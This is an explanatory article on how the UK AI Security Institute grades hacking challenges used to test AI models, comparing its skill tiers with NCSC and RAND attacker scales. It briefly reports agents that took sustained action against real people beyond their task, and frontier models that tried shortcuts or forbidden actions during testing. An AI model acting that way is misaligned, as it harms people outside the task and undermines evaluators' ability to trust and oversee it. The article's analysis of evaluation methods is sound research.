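# How the UK AI Security Institute matches hacking challenges to attacker skill levels

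## Testing AI models with hacking challenges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, including hacking. Much of its work on hacking uses short puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in software set up for the purpose. The Institute sorts these puzzles by the skill a person would need to solve them, in four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The tiers describe a model's hacking ability in terms of human careers, so people without a background in computer security, including most ministers, can understand the results.

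### The Institute and its access to new models

The British government set up the Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Its testing role dates from the AI summit at Bletchley Park, where, according to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable general models of their time.

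Hacking skill is dual-use, since a model that finds a flaw in a program can help a developer fix it or a thief exploit it. Judging by AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025), the Institute worries most about attacks on critical national infrastructure and profitable cybercrime on a larger scale. The agenda also includes two aims that bear directly on the tiers, which are to learn how much expertise a person needs to draw a given ability out of a model and whether models let less sophisticated attackers do things they otherwise could not.

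AI companies also test their own models for hacking ability, but AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives two reasons for a state to do so too. One is independence, since an outside tester has no product to sell. The other is that working out how an attack would unfold often takes sensitive information about who the attackers are and how they operate, which a government body can use but a company mostly can't. The Institute's partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency.

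The Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, when the Trump administration dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The Institute does not seem to want a regulator's powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), it offers developers expertise and says it does not wish to mandate requirements.

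Even willing companies tend to give access only shortly before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had what they called a limited period of access when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In that time, staff ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks, checked the results for faults, fixed the prompts and test environments, ran the full set of tests and wrote up their findings. The institutes warned that ordinary users, with months to experiment, would probably get more out of the model than the testers had.

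In 2024, AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting, and that deep investigation by human experts can take several weeks. To save time, the Institute designs and reviews its experiments, and drafts the report of results, before it receives the model. Tests that run by themselves and have one right answer are very useful when time is this short.

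### How a model attempts a challenge

Capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, come from competitions for human hackers. The organisers hide a secret string of text, the flag, in a computer system or a file. Contestants can reach it only by exploiting a weakness in the system or analysing how the software works. CAISI, the Institute's American counterpart, describes CTFs as gamified problems for testing human hackers' skills.

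US AISI and UK AISI give a harmless sample instruction that tells the model only that the flag is at a certain web address and asks it to find the flag. Suppose the model fetches the page and sees only a login form. It might then read the page's code, find a password that a developer left in a comment, log in and see the flag on the next screen. (The login form is an invented detail, but the reasoning is typical.) The Institute deliberately keeps its instructions this brief because more detail would make the challenge easier. Where a public competition had given its human contestants more information, the testers shortened the instructions to the same level of detail.

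A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. The scaffold in the 2024 joint test ran a simple loop:

1. It sent the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that had happened so far.
2. The model wrote out some reasoning about the situation and ended with a proposed action.
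3. The scaffold turned that proposal into a command, ran it inside a sealed-off virtual environment, added the output to the record and went back to the first step.

The loop stopped when the model found the flag or used up its allowance. The model had much the same tools as a human contestant: a command line, a way to run Python programs, a file editor, and Ghidra, a program that translates compiled software back into readable code. It worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools.

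A better scaffold can raise a model's score without any change to the model. In one experiment in the AISI trends report, staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as much text to reach a 25% success rate. A published score therefore measures a model with a particular set of tools, and an attacker's tools may be better or worse.

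Internet access is the most awkward tool to grant. The Institute gave it to agents (models that act in steps through a scaffold) in one cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The Institute disclosed this in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its internet controls and added live monitoring, and was able to resume most of its testing.

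Each attempt also has a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write before the attempt ends. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Caps keep tests affordable and make models comparable, and for a long time they seemed to reduce accuracy only a little. Older models would lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake, and giving them more tokens didn't help. In March 2026, AISI reported from work with the security firm Irregular that this had changed around November 2025, and that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

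The Institute now uses more than one token cap. For the results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier tiers and 50 million on the two harder ones. In May 2026, AISI acknowledged that the smaller cap, together with a simple scaffold, understates what models can do, but it kept that cap and scaffold in its measurements of task length for comparison. A failure under such a cap is weak evidence that a model can't solve the task, because the model may only have run out of tokens.

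A model's results also vary from one run to the next, so the Institute gives it several attempts at each challenge. The Institute allowed three attempts in its first published tests, ten in the joint test of November 2024 and five for more recent models.

Scoring is easy because the flag is a fixed string, so a program can check the model's submission without an expert. In the joint test, some attempts found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, and staff marked those as correct by hand. A correct flag also doesn't show how the model got it. All five models in one set of Institute tests tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026).

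### Threat actors, uplift and replacement

In security, a threat actor is a person or group that carries out attacks or might do so. The term covers both opportunistic criminals who try many targets and state agencies that spend a year on one. Early on, the Institute distinguished two ways an AI model could help threat actors. The model could tell a user how to exploit a weakness, or an attacker could have it work on a target without human oversight.

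The first is a case of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The second is replacement, where the model does a skilled attacker's work with little or no skilled human input.

A person with no security training who wanted to steal a small firm's customer database might ask a chatbot for help. The chatbot might suggest a scan, explain the error messages they paste back and correct their commands until, after several evenings, they get in. The uplift is the difference between that result and what they would have managed with a search engine in the same time. If they instead gave an agent the firm's web address, and it scanned the site, found the flaw, exploited it and copied the database without further help, the model would have replaced the skilled hacker they would otherwise have had to hire or become.

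Uplift and replacement can overlap. Someone with an agent that replaces an expert has also gained a great deal of uplift, probably more than any amount of advice would give. But a model can provide plenty of uplift even if it performs very poorly on its own, and measuring each requires different evidence. Uplift studies need human participants. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), for example, 157 participants attempted security challenges, half with AI tools and half without. Researchers can test replacement without recruiting anyone, by giving an agent a target and letting it work unaided.

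A capture-the-flag score measures what a model can do without human help, but it covers only a small part of what an attacker does. AISI notes that even its expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines.

In the 2024 joint test, a human tester also gave the model hints or corrected its course on a few tasks it had failed alone, to find out how little help would be enough. One task, My Place, required the model to exploit three weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently identified two of them, but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic one, even with extra hints. On another task, it found every device on a network and drew up a correct plan, but could not carry it out. A novice working with the model would presumably have got stuck where it did, but someone who already knew cryptography might have found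 it a real help with My Place. Automatic scoring does not capture this difference because it records both tasks as failures.

In 2024, AISI advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It said the tests were meant to indicate the findings of expert testers and of trials with people.

### From school puzzles to professional skill

The Institute did not start with professional tiers. Its first technical post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*, graded hacking challenges by the kind of student they were written for. AISI (2024) reported there on five publicly available models, which it tested in April 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and identified only by colours. The challenges came from three places:

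| Source | Intended solver | Number of challenges |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, from Carnegie Mellon University | High-school students | 83 |
| CSAW, from New York University | University students | 12 |
| Written privately by experts for the Institute | No student level given | 10 |

Models had three attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file, which means working out what a program does from its finished form, but they failed at the other kinds of problem. Solutions to public challenges circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training. The private challenges, whose solutions were unpublished, helped check for this. Models did about as well on them as on the public ones, which suggests that they weren't simply reproducing memorized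 answers, although ten challenges is a small sample.

"High-school level" refers to the participants a competition's organisers had in mind. The label is easy to understand, but it is of very little use to a government trying to judge how dangerous a model is. AISI acknowledged part of this problem at the time, noting that the public challenges were designed to be educational and might not test the skills that matter most in an attack.

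The labels had changed by November 2024. For the joint test, expert reviewers rated 47 challenges by the skill level needed to solve them, on a scale tied to professional experience in security. Fifteen came from CSAW, the same university competition as before. One public puzzle about stealing an administrator's login was rated a "cybersecurity apprentice" task.

That scale was more useful, but it also invites readers to infer more from a score. The word "apprentice" describes a person's job and abilities, and the Institute's later definition of the apprentice tier mentions opportunistic cyber criminals. US AISI and UK AISI had already cautioned that there was no guarantee their tasks reflected realistic workflows for the actors in the labels, but readers of a headline score rarely see that caution. If they read that a model solves most apprentice-level tasks, they could easily conclude that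 it can turn a beginner into such a criminal, or do the criminal's work unaided. This raises the question of whether a task's difficulty shows which attackers a model could help or replace.

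## The four skill tiers and the attackers they name

The Institute set out full definitions of its tiers in the glossary of its December 2025 trends report. AISI calls them "task difficulty levels", although each entry describes a kind of person:

| Tier | Background or experience | Example occupations | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cybersecurity; high-school to university level, with some technical skill | Data analyst, engineer | None |
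| Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional security work; at least university-level security knowledge | None | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic cyber criminals |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years of professional security work, or technical expertise in one part of the field | Security operations centre analyst | Ransomware developers |
| Expert | At least 10 years in the field; deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence | None | None |

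Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's network for signs of attack. The practitioner entry therefore includes both a criminal programmer and a defender who would try to catch them.

The tiers grade tasks, so "ransomware developers" indicates only how capable the solver would have to be, and a practitioner task need not involve ransomware. AISI also grades single steps of longer attacks. In its cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack through many linked steps, each flag has its own difficulty level.

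Only the two middle tiers name attackers. The lowest describes people with ordinary technical jobs, and the expert entry gives neither an occupation nor a criminal role. When a model solves an expert task, readers can't tell from the glossary which attackers could do the same, and they may well think of government hackers. A year earlier, however, the Institute had put government hackers on separate levels above expert.

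### The nation-state levels

US AISI and UK AISI printed that longer scale in their report on the joint test of November 2024:

| Level | Skills |
|---|---|
| 0 | No cybersecurity skills in the area concerned |
| 1 | Technical non-expert |
| 2 | Cybersecurity apprentice |
| 3 | Cybersecurity practitioner |
| 4 | Cybersecurity expert |
| 5 | Moderately resourced nation state |
| 6 | Well-resourced nation state |

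In 2024, the apprentice and practitioner tiers already had their current year ranges. An expert was a veteran with deep knowledge of different areas, with no minimum number of years. The only attackers on the scale were the two kinds of state at the top. The 2025 glossary removes the states and adds criminals in the middle. It gives no reason for either change.

Most tasks in the joint test tested skills at levels 1 and 2, a few tested levels 3 and 4, and none went higher. The testers wrote that they would need more tasks at higher levels to find the limits of models' abilities as models improved. On a scale that stops at expert, every harder task has to go into the expert tier. That tier could include both a puzzle that one veteran solves in an afternoon and a problem that would take a large state team a year. A high score there shows that a model can solve the expert tasks in the set, but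 not whether it could solve much harder ones.

This matters more now that some of the latest models have reached the limit of what AISI's narrow tasks can measure, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Narrow tasks are AISI's name for self-contained challenges like those in the tiers, and it estimated that the longest would take an expert 12 hours. It has since built harder cyber ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. That is strong evidence of ability beyond short puzzles, but it doesn't put a model at level 5 or 6, because those levels refer to a state's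 resources, while the range is hard because of the network's defences.

The bottom of the old scale is also gone. The lowest tier is now a data analyst or engineer, which leaves out people with no technical background. This omission matters to anyone interested in uplift, since people who have never used a command line are surely part of the worry about AI and hacking.

The 2024 scale also rated skill area by area. It covered nine areas, from finding vulnerabilities to planning an attack, and one task could have different levels in different areas. Breaking out of a "chroot jail", a closed-off part of a computer's file system, counted as apprentice work in exploiting vulnerabilities and in handling operating systems, but as non-expert work in networking. The joint test left out three of the nine areas:

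- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access
- writing and using malicious code
- knowledge of critical national infrastructure

A criminal who relies on phishing, sending fake messages to steal passwords, could be very successful with little of the skill that hacking puzzles measure. For social engineering and malicious code, the 2024 testers thought that trials with people and probing by experts might reveal more detail than automated tasks. AISI has since listed malware development among the skills it tests.

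### How many years each tier means

The years of experience associated with a tier vary between publications. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the government's press release for the trends report, describes an expert task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience". Two later AISI posts, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), use slightly different wording.

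| Publication | Apprentice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI, November 2024 | 1–3 years | A veteran, no figure |
| AISI, trends report, glossary | 1–3 years | At least 10 years |
| AISI, trends report, milestones | Under 1 year | 10 years or more |
| Government press release, December 2025 | No figure | Up to 10 years |
| AISI, March 2026 | No figure | 10 years' worth |
| AISI, July 2026 | Roughly 1–3 years | 10 years or more |

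One to three years of experience is the better figure for the apprentice tier. That range appears in the trends report and in material from before and after it, and only the milestone differs. Both figures describe someone early in a career, so the difference hardly changes what an apprentice task is like, but it does change how fast progress looks. The milestone runs from under one year of experience in 2023 to ten years or more in 2025, which, read literally, is more than a tenfold rise in two years. With the glossary's figures, the starting point is anything up to three years.

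The press release's wording is worse because "up to" turns a minimum into a maximum. Read literally, it would fit a practitioner task, which calls for three to ten years. This is most likely a slip, and "at least" is the wording to rely on. The government was more careful elsewhere in the release, explaining that the results come from controlled tests and do not assess real-world risk.

The ten-year figure is an estimate of who would be needed for a task, and AISI often softens it with "typically". "Requiring ten years of experience" sounds as if people with eight years had tried the task and failed. In a summary of its findings, the Institute instead described tasks "intended for experts with over ten years of experience". That wording is better because it identifies the people the task is aimed at without suggesting that anyone else has been ruled out.

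### Schooling, jobs and crime on one scale

The definitions use a mix of schooling, years at work, occupation and criminal role. When these criteria place someone in different tiers, the glossary has no rule for choosing between them. For example, a self-taught nineteen-year-old who breaks into online shops for money is an apprentice under the criminal role criterion, as an opportunistic cyber criminal. But they have never held a security job, so they fall below apprentice by years of work. If they also write their own ransomware, they are a practitioner.

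Cookie Injection, the joint test's puzzle about an administrator's login, shows the same conflict. Its apprentice label stands for one to three years of professional experience, but it came from the university competition CSAW, so most of its intended solvers had presumably never worked in security. The label does fit their education, since the apprentice tier requires at least university-level knowledge.

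Years of experience probably track offensive skill only loosely. Someone with ten years in security will usually know more than someone with one, but a lot depends on how they spent the time. An analyst who has read alerts for eight years may never have written an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, while someone who has spent two years writing only exploits may be very good at it. AISI partly allows for this in the practitioner entry, where technical expertise in one domain can replace the three to ten years of experience. The area-by-area ratings of 2024 also allowed for it, since a person can be an expert in one area and an apprentice in another. The glossary contains no evidence for drawing the lines at one, three and ten years.

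The tiers are useful for ranking tasks as long as harder tasks go into higher tiers, whatever years of experience are attached to them. The years become a problem when a reader uses a tier to describe an attacker, because they then look like a measurement.

The Institute also measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert, which avoids relying on job titles. AISI considers timed attempts by people more objective than the alternatives. It has timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. These times depend on the expert, since a different one might be faster or slower. They also don't measure the skill a task requires, because a task that takes an expert ten minutes might still be impossible for a beginner.

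### Scales that start from attackers

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had sorted attackers into groups nearly two years before the glossary appeared. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), it used three categories and forecast how much AI would help each with different parts of an attack over the following two years. Two of those parts are shown here:

| Attackers | Intent | Skill and resources | Expected gain in social engineering | Expected gain in malware and exploits |
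|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | High | Highly skilled in AI and hacking, well resourced | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime groups | High | Skilled, with some limits on resources | Uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic cyber criminals, hacktivists | Opportunistic | Novice skills, limited resources | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base |

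Without hacktivists, who hack for a political cause, the NCSC's third category matches the attackers in the apprentice entry almost word for word and in the same order. The Institute probably took the phrase from the NCSC, which is one of its partners and published first. But the glossary doesn't credit a source, and both bodies may have used wording already common in government.

If the Institute did borrow the phrase, it placed these attackers at a higher skill level than the NCSC does. The NCSC credits them with "novice cyber skills", but the glossary uses "novice" for the technical non-expert and gives the same hackers for hire and opportunistic criminals one to three years of professional experience. A newspaper report that AI could now match "novice" attackers might therefore mean either of two tiers, depending on whose definition it used.

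The forecasts also show how much a single skill rating leaves out. The NCSC expected AI to help its least skilled category most with social engineering, phishing and passwords, and not with lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). The joint test of 2024 didn't cover social engineering, so an apprentice-level score didn't measure the area where the NCSC expected these attackers to gain most. The forecast period is over and models have improved a great deal since, but the difference between the activities is still relevant.

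The NCSC no longer seems committed to the three categories. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), it dropped the table and referred more loosely to highly capable state actors, skilled cyber actors and novice cyber criminals. It still grouped hackers for hire with novices.

RAND, an American research organisation, classifies attackers by money, staff and time as well as skill. Its scale, published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), has five levels of "operational capacity", or OC. RAND created it to work out how well AI companies must protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

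| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have access | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
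| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's levels describe operations, so the same attacker can appear at more than one of them. An experienced hacker who launches untargeted attacks is at OC1, but would be at OC2 after spending several weeks on one victim. The Institute's tiers can't make this distinction because a person's years of experience don't change with the operation. RAND also specifies that each level's detailed definition overrides its title, such as "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", which is only an example. The glossary doesn't say what to do when the parts of a definition disagree.

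Above OC3, individual skill accounts for less and less of the difference between levels. The ten people at OC3 are already experienced professionals. OC4 has ten times as many people, ten times the money and state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications. Expertise jumps again only at OC5. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal a model includes bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins as well as exploiting software flaws. After consulting experts, RAND concluded that eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for attackers below OC4. The experts disagreed more about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do than about the lower levels, which suggests that reviewers would also find it hard to rate a "nation-state" task.

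The time required also differs greatly. Even OC1, RAND's amateur attempt, takes one person several days, whereas the Institute's longest narrow task takes an expert about 12 hours. An amateur is slower than an expert, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a real operation at any OC level is much bigger than a typical puzzle.

### The three scales side by side

The matches in this table are approximate and based on the wording of the definitions. The last two rows for states use levels that the Institute published in 2024 but later omitted.

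| Institute | Nearest NCSC category | Nearest RAND level | Where they do not line up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | None | Below OC1, or its lower end | OC1 assumes some professional security expertise |
| Apprentice | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | OC1, perhaps OC2 | The NCSC calls these attackers novices |
| Practitioner | Organised crime groups | OC2 for one person, OC3 for a group | A ransomware developer may be one member of a group |
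| Expert | None of its own | None of its own | Veterans could work at OC2 or any level above it |
| Level 5, moderately resourced state (2024) | Capable states | Roughly OC4 | The NCSC puts crime groups and companies in the same category |
| Level 6, well-resourced state (2024) | Highly capable states | OC4 or OC5 | RAND's level depends on how much the state commits |
| None | None | OC3, insiders | Access matters more than hacking skill |

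The scales are most alike on the lone criminal, though they differ on how skilled that person is. They differ most on the expert, whom the Institute defines as one very experienced person. The NCSC and RAND have no such category, because an expert working alone poses a very different threat from the same expert inside an intelligence agency. Reading "expert-level" as "nation-state-level" therefore assumes staff, money, infrastructure and legal protection that no one has tested for.

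Insiders are hard to place for the opposite reason. A disgruntled employee who already has a password may need almost no hacking skill, but RAND still puts them at OC3 because a company must invest about as much to stop them as to stop a criminal group. On the Institute's scale, the same employee could be a technical non-expert.

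## How a challenge is assigned to a tier

The tiers describe people, so someone has to judge which of those people could solve each challenge. The Institute explained how it makes that judgement in the report on the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. The explanation had hardly changed a month later, when US AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1. The Institute's trends report and its 2026 posts contain more results by tier but much less about how it rates the tasks.

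### Who rates the tasks

Security experts inside and outside the Institute privately wrote 32 of the 47 challenges in each 2024 test, and the rest came from the CSAW competition. The person who wrote or adapted a challenge proposed its rating. A cybersecurity researcher at the Institute then adjusted the proposed ratings to make them consistent across the set. For the CSAW challenges, the reviewers also had information about how the human contestants did.

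US AISI and UK AISI defined the ratings as "the expected level of capability an actor would need to solve a challenge". An apprentice rating is therefore an expert's forecast that someone with one to three years in security could solve the task, and nobody with that experience had to try it first.

A task's author isn't an ideal judge of its difficulty. Someone who planted a weakness knows exactly where it is, and may underestimate how long others would spend looking in the wrong place. An author might also overrate a task that took a lot of work to build. One researcher reviews all the ratings, which helps by putting those from strict and lenient authors on the same scale. But this can't correct the researcher's own mistakes. If they think apprentices are more skilled than most really are, the tasks rated for apprentices will be too hard for most of them.

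Competition results are the only outside check in the procedure, and they cover less than a third of the tasks. The two reports don't specify whether reviewers looked at how many teams solved a task, how quickly, or both. Either figure would help rank the 15 tasks by difficulty, but CSAW is a student competition, so neither shows how many years of professional experience a solver needs. Some contestants may also have had fuller instructions than the model got, which would have made their version of the task easier.

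US AISI had similar trouble with its half of the o1 test. It used 40 public challenges from four professional-level competitions, with a record of how long the fastest team took to solve each challenge. Team sizes varied between competitions, and one competition's records covered only the top eight teams. US AISI and UK AISI called contestants' performance a noisy measure of difficulty and suggested collecting more results from people under controlled conditions.

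The private tasks had no contestants. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reported that the Institute's cyber team was therefore asking people to attempt its custom challenges to see how far they got. The Institute has since timed experts on part of its suite, but their times can't show whether an apprentice could complete the same tasks.

### A level for each skill

The nine skill areas, or domains, that reviewers rated separately in 2024 were:

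| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | Finding weaknesses |
| Vulnerability exploitation | Using weaknesses, often by writing short programs |
| Social engineering | Tricking people into giving access |
| Malicious code | Writing code that stays in a system, hijacks it and exploits its resources |
| Network operations | Using network technology for malicious ends |
| Operating systems | Navigating and manipulating systems, mainly Linux and Windows |
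| Critical national infrastructure | Knowing how such systems and their supply chains work, including how to get past internal security |
| Attack planning | Identifying the steps of a complex attack |
| Attack execution | Carrying out long tasks that need several skills |

The Institute described the list as provisional. Discovery, exploitation and social engineering help an attacker get into a system, while knowledge of networks and operating systems is useful at every stage. The November report lists malicious code as a domain the Institute did not assess, but one of the report's example tasks has a rating in that domain. In December the testers counted two such tasks.

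No task tested all nine domains, and some tested only one. A task's full rating is therefore a profile that gives a level for each domain it tests and leaves the others blank. The table shows how much the profiles vary across four of the published examples. Level 1 means technical non-expert and level 2 means apprentice. The last two columns are calculated from the published levels.

| Task | What the solver must do | Profile | Highest level | Average level |
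|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Assembly 5 | Work out what a deliberately obscured program does | Discovery 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chroot Jail | Break out of a closed-off part of a file system | Exploitation 2, networks 1, operating systems 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| DNS Cache Poisoning | Corrupt a network's address records so that victims reach the wrong machine | Exploitation 1, malicious code 1, networks 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
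| Remote Code Execution | Use a poorly secured terminal to get login credentials, then use those to break into another machine | Discovery 2, operating systems 1, planning 1, execution 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

The reviewers attributed the difficulty of Chroot Jail to both exploitation and the operating system. In Remote Code Execution, they thought the hard part was finding the weakness, and they expected that a technical person with little security knowledge could plan and carry out the rest once it was found.

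These profiles still involve a good deal of judgement. For example, Remote Code Execution has no level for exploitation, even though the solver has to exploit a machine. The reviewers may have thought using stolen credentials was too easy to count, or included it under attack execution. Another reviewer could reasonably have assigned a level for exploitation.

### From a profile to one label

The headline results use only one label per task. In November, US AISI and UK AISI counted 29 technical non-expert tasks and 14 apprentice tasks, which leaves four of the 47 for the practitioner and expert tiers. Someone must have reduced each task's profile to a single level to get these totals, but neither report states the rule.

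One possible rule is to take the highest level in the profile. Chroot Jail, DNS Cache Poisoning and Remote Code Execution would then all be apprentice tasks. Another is to average the levels and round to the nearest whole number. Chroot Jail would still be an apprentice task, but the other two would drop to technical non-expert. The choice of rule could move many tasks between tiers even if the levels in their profiles stayed the same.

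The Institute may have used the highest level, since the testers called DNS Cache Poisoning an apprentice-level task, which matches its highest rating and not its average. But they also said they often described a task by its level in the domain under discussion, and they called this one apprentice-level in a passage on network operations, where it does have an apprentice rating. They described another task, My Place, as "practitioner - expert level", so their short descriptions didn't always give a single tier.

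Taking the highest level makes more sense than averaging for a task with several necessary steps. For example, a task might need expert exploitation and three skills at the lowest level. The average is 1.75, which rounds to apprentice, but an apprentice couldn't get the flag without the expert exploitation.

Using the highest level also has a drawback, because rating one domain too high can put the whole task in too high a tier. Suppose a task tests four domains, all truly at non-expert level, and reviewers have a one-in-ten chance of rating any domain one level too high. If the errors are independent, the chance that the task is wrongly rated apprentice is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. For a task that tests one domain, the chance is only 10%. Tasks that combine many skills would therefore tend to end up in tiers that are too high.

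Under either rule, a single label leaves out information that matters for uplift. According to its profile, Remote Code Execution is beyond a data analyst mainly because of one step, finding the weakness, so a model that could do only that step might be all the help the analyst needs. For Chroot Jail, the analyst would need help with both exploitation and the operating system. Labelling both tasks "apprentice" hides the fact that a novice is closer to solving Remote Code Execution.

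Profiles also affect how a failure should be interpreted. A model that knows enough about networks might still fail Chroot Jail because it can't exploit the weakness, and the failure would lower its score for network operations. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged this bias in December and listed several things that reduce it, such as tasks that test a single domain and a wide range of tasks. They also mentioned a scoring mechanism, but the section they cite for it is about experts reviewing transcripts of the o1 test and doesn't describe one.

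They also argued that a model's skills usually correlate across tasks, so a model that is good in one domain is likely to be good in the rest. If so, the profile matters less for describing models than for describing people, whose skills can be much more uneven.

The domains overlap so much that it's hard to score them separately. Of the 29 tasks that tested operating systems, all but one also tested something else. Both reports state that 13 of these 29 overlap with "the 12 Network Operations tasks", which is impossible. Elsewhere the November report lists 22 network tasks, 18 at non-expert level and four above it, so the 12 is probably a mistake. The counts for single domains may therefore not be reliable.

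### How reliable the ratings are

The testers noted that task difficulty wasn't graded blind, so reviewers could know where a task came from and be influenced by it. They raised this when comparing models' scores on public and private tasks to check whether models had memorised public solutions. Models scored slightly lower on the private tasks, which could be a sign of memorisation. But the private tasks in a tier might also have been harder than the public ones, if knowing the source affected how reviewers graded them. The small number of tasks and the different mix in each group added to the uncertainty.

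Knowing how models perform could also influence a rater. A rater who sees several models easily solve a practitioner task may decide that it belongs in the apprentice tier. If raters kept moving such tasks down, scores in the practitioner tier would stay low because the tasks that models could solve would no longer be in it. The reports contain no sign that this happened, but they don't describe any safeguard against it.

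Neither report gives a figure for how often raters agreed. If the Institute kept each author's proposed rating, it could roughly estimate agreement from how often its in-house researcher changed them. That estimate would probably be too high, since people who have seen someone else's rating tend to stay close to it. A better test would be to have two or more experts rate every task independently, without seeing the author's proposal, the source of the task or any model results.

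Simple percentages of agreement would be misleading, because most of the 2024 tasks were in one tier. If two raters assigned tiers at random in the proportions 29, 14 and 4, with practitioner and expert counted together, they would still agree on about 48% of tasks. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

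Raters who agreed on 75% of tasks would get a kappa of (0.75 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 0.52, which is only roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A weighted kappa would suit the tiers better because it penalises a disagreement between non-expert and expert more than one between neighbouring tiers.

Even experts who largely agree on the ratings could all be making the same mistake, because they may have forgotten what it's like to be a beginner. To check the ratings, the Institute would need to have people from each tier attempt the tasks and see, for example, whether most apprentices solve the apprentice tasks and most non-experts fail them.

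Rating errors matter most in the upper tiers, where there are few tasks. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI counted only two expert-level tasks. The number of apprentice tasks had fallen from 14 to 13 since November, without explanation, although the full set still had 47 tasks. In a tier that small, moving one task in or out can change a model's score for the tier by several percentage points. In 2025 the Institute announced the first model to complete an expert-level task, a result that depends on the tasks it solved having been rated correctly.

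The testers cautioned that even a perfectly rated task may have little to do with the daily work of the people its label describes.

### The suite in 2026

The set of tasks has since roughly doubled. In July 2026, UK AISI gave its size as 96 tasks, and used 70 of them to compare new models with older ones. It published the number in each tier only for those 70:

| Tier | Joint test, November 2024 | Comparison set, July 2026 |
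|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 29 (62%) | 18 (26%) |
| Apprentice | 14 (30%) | 25 (36%) |
| Practitioner and expert | 4 (9%) | 27 (39%), of which 19 practitioner and 8 expert |
| Total | 47 | 70 |

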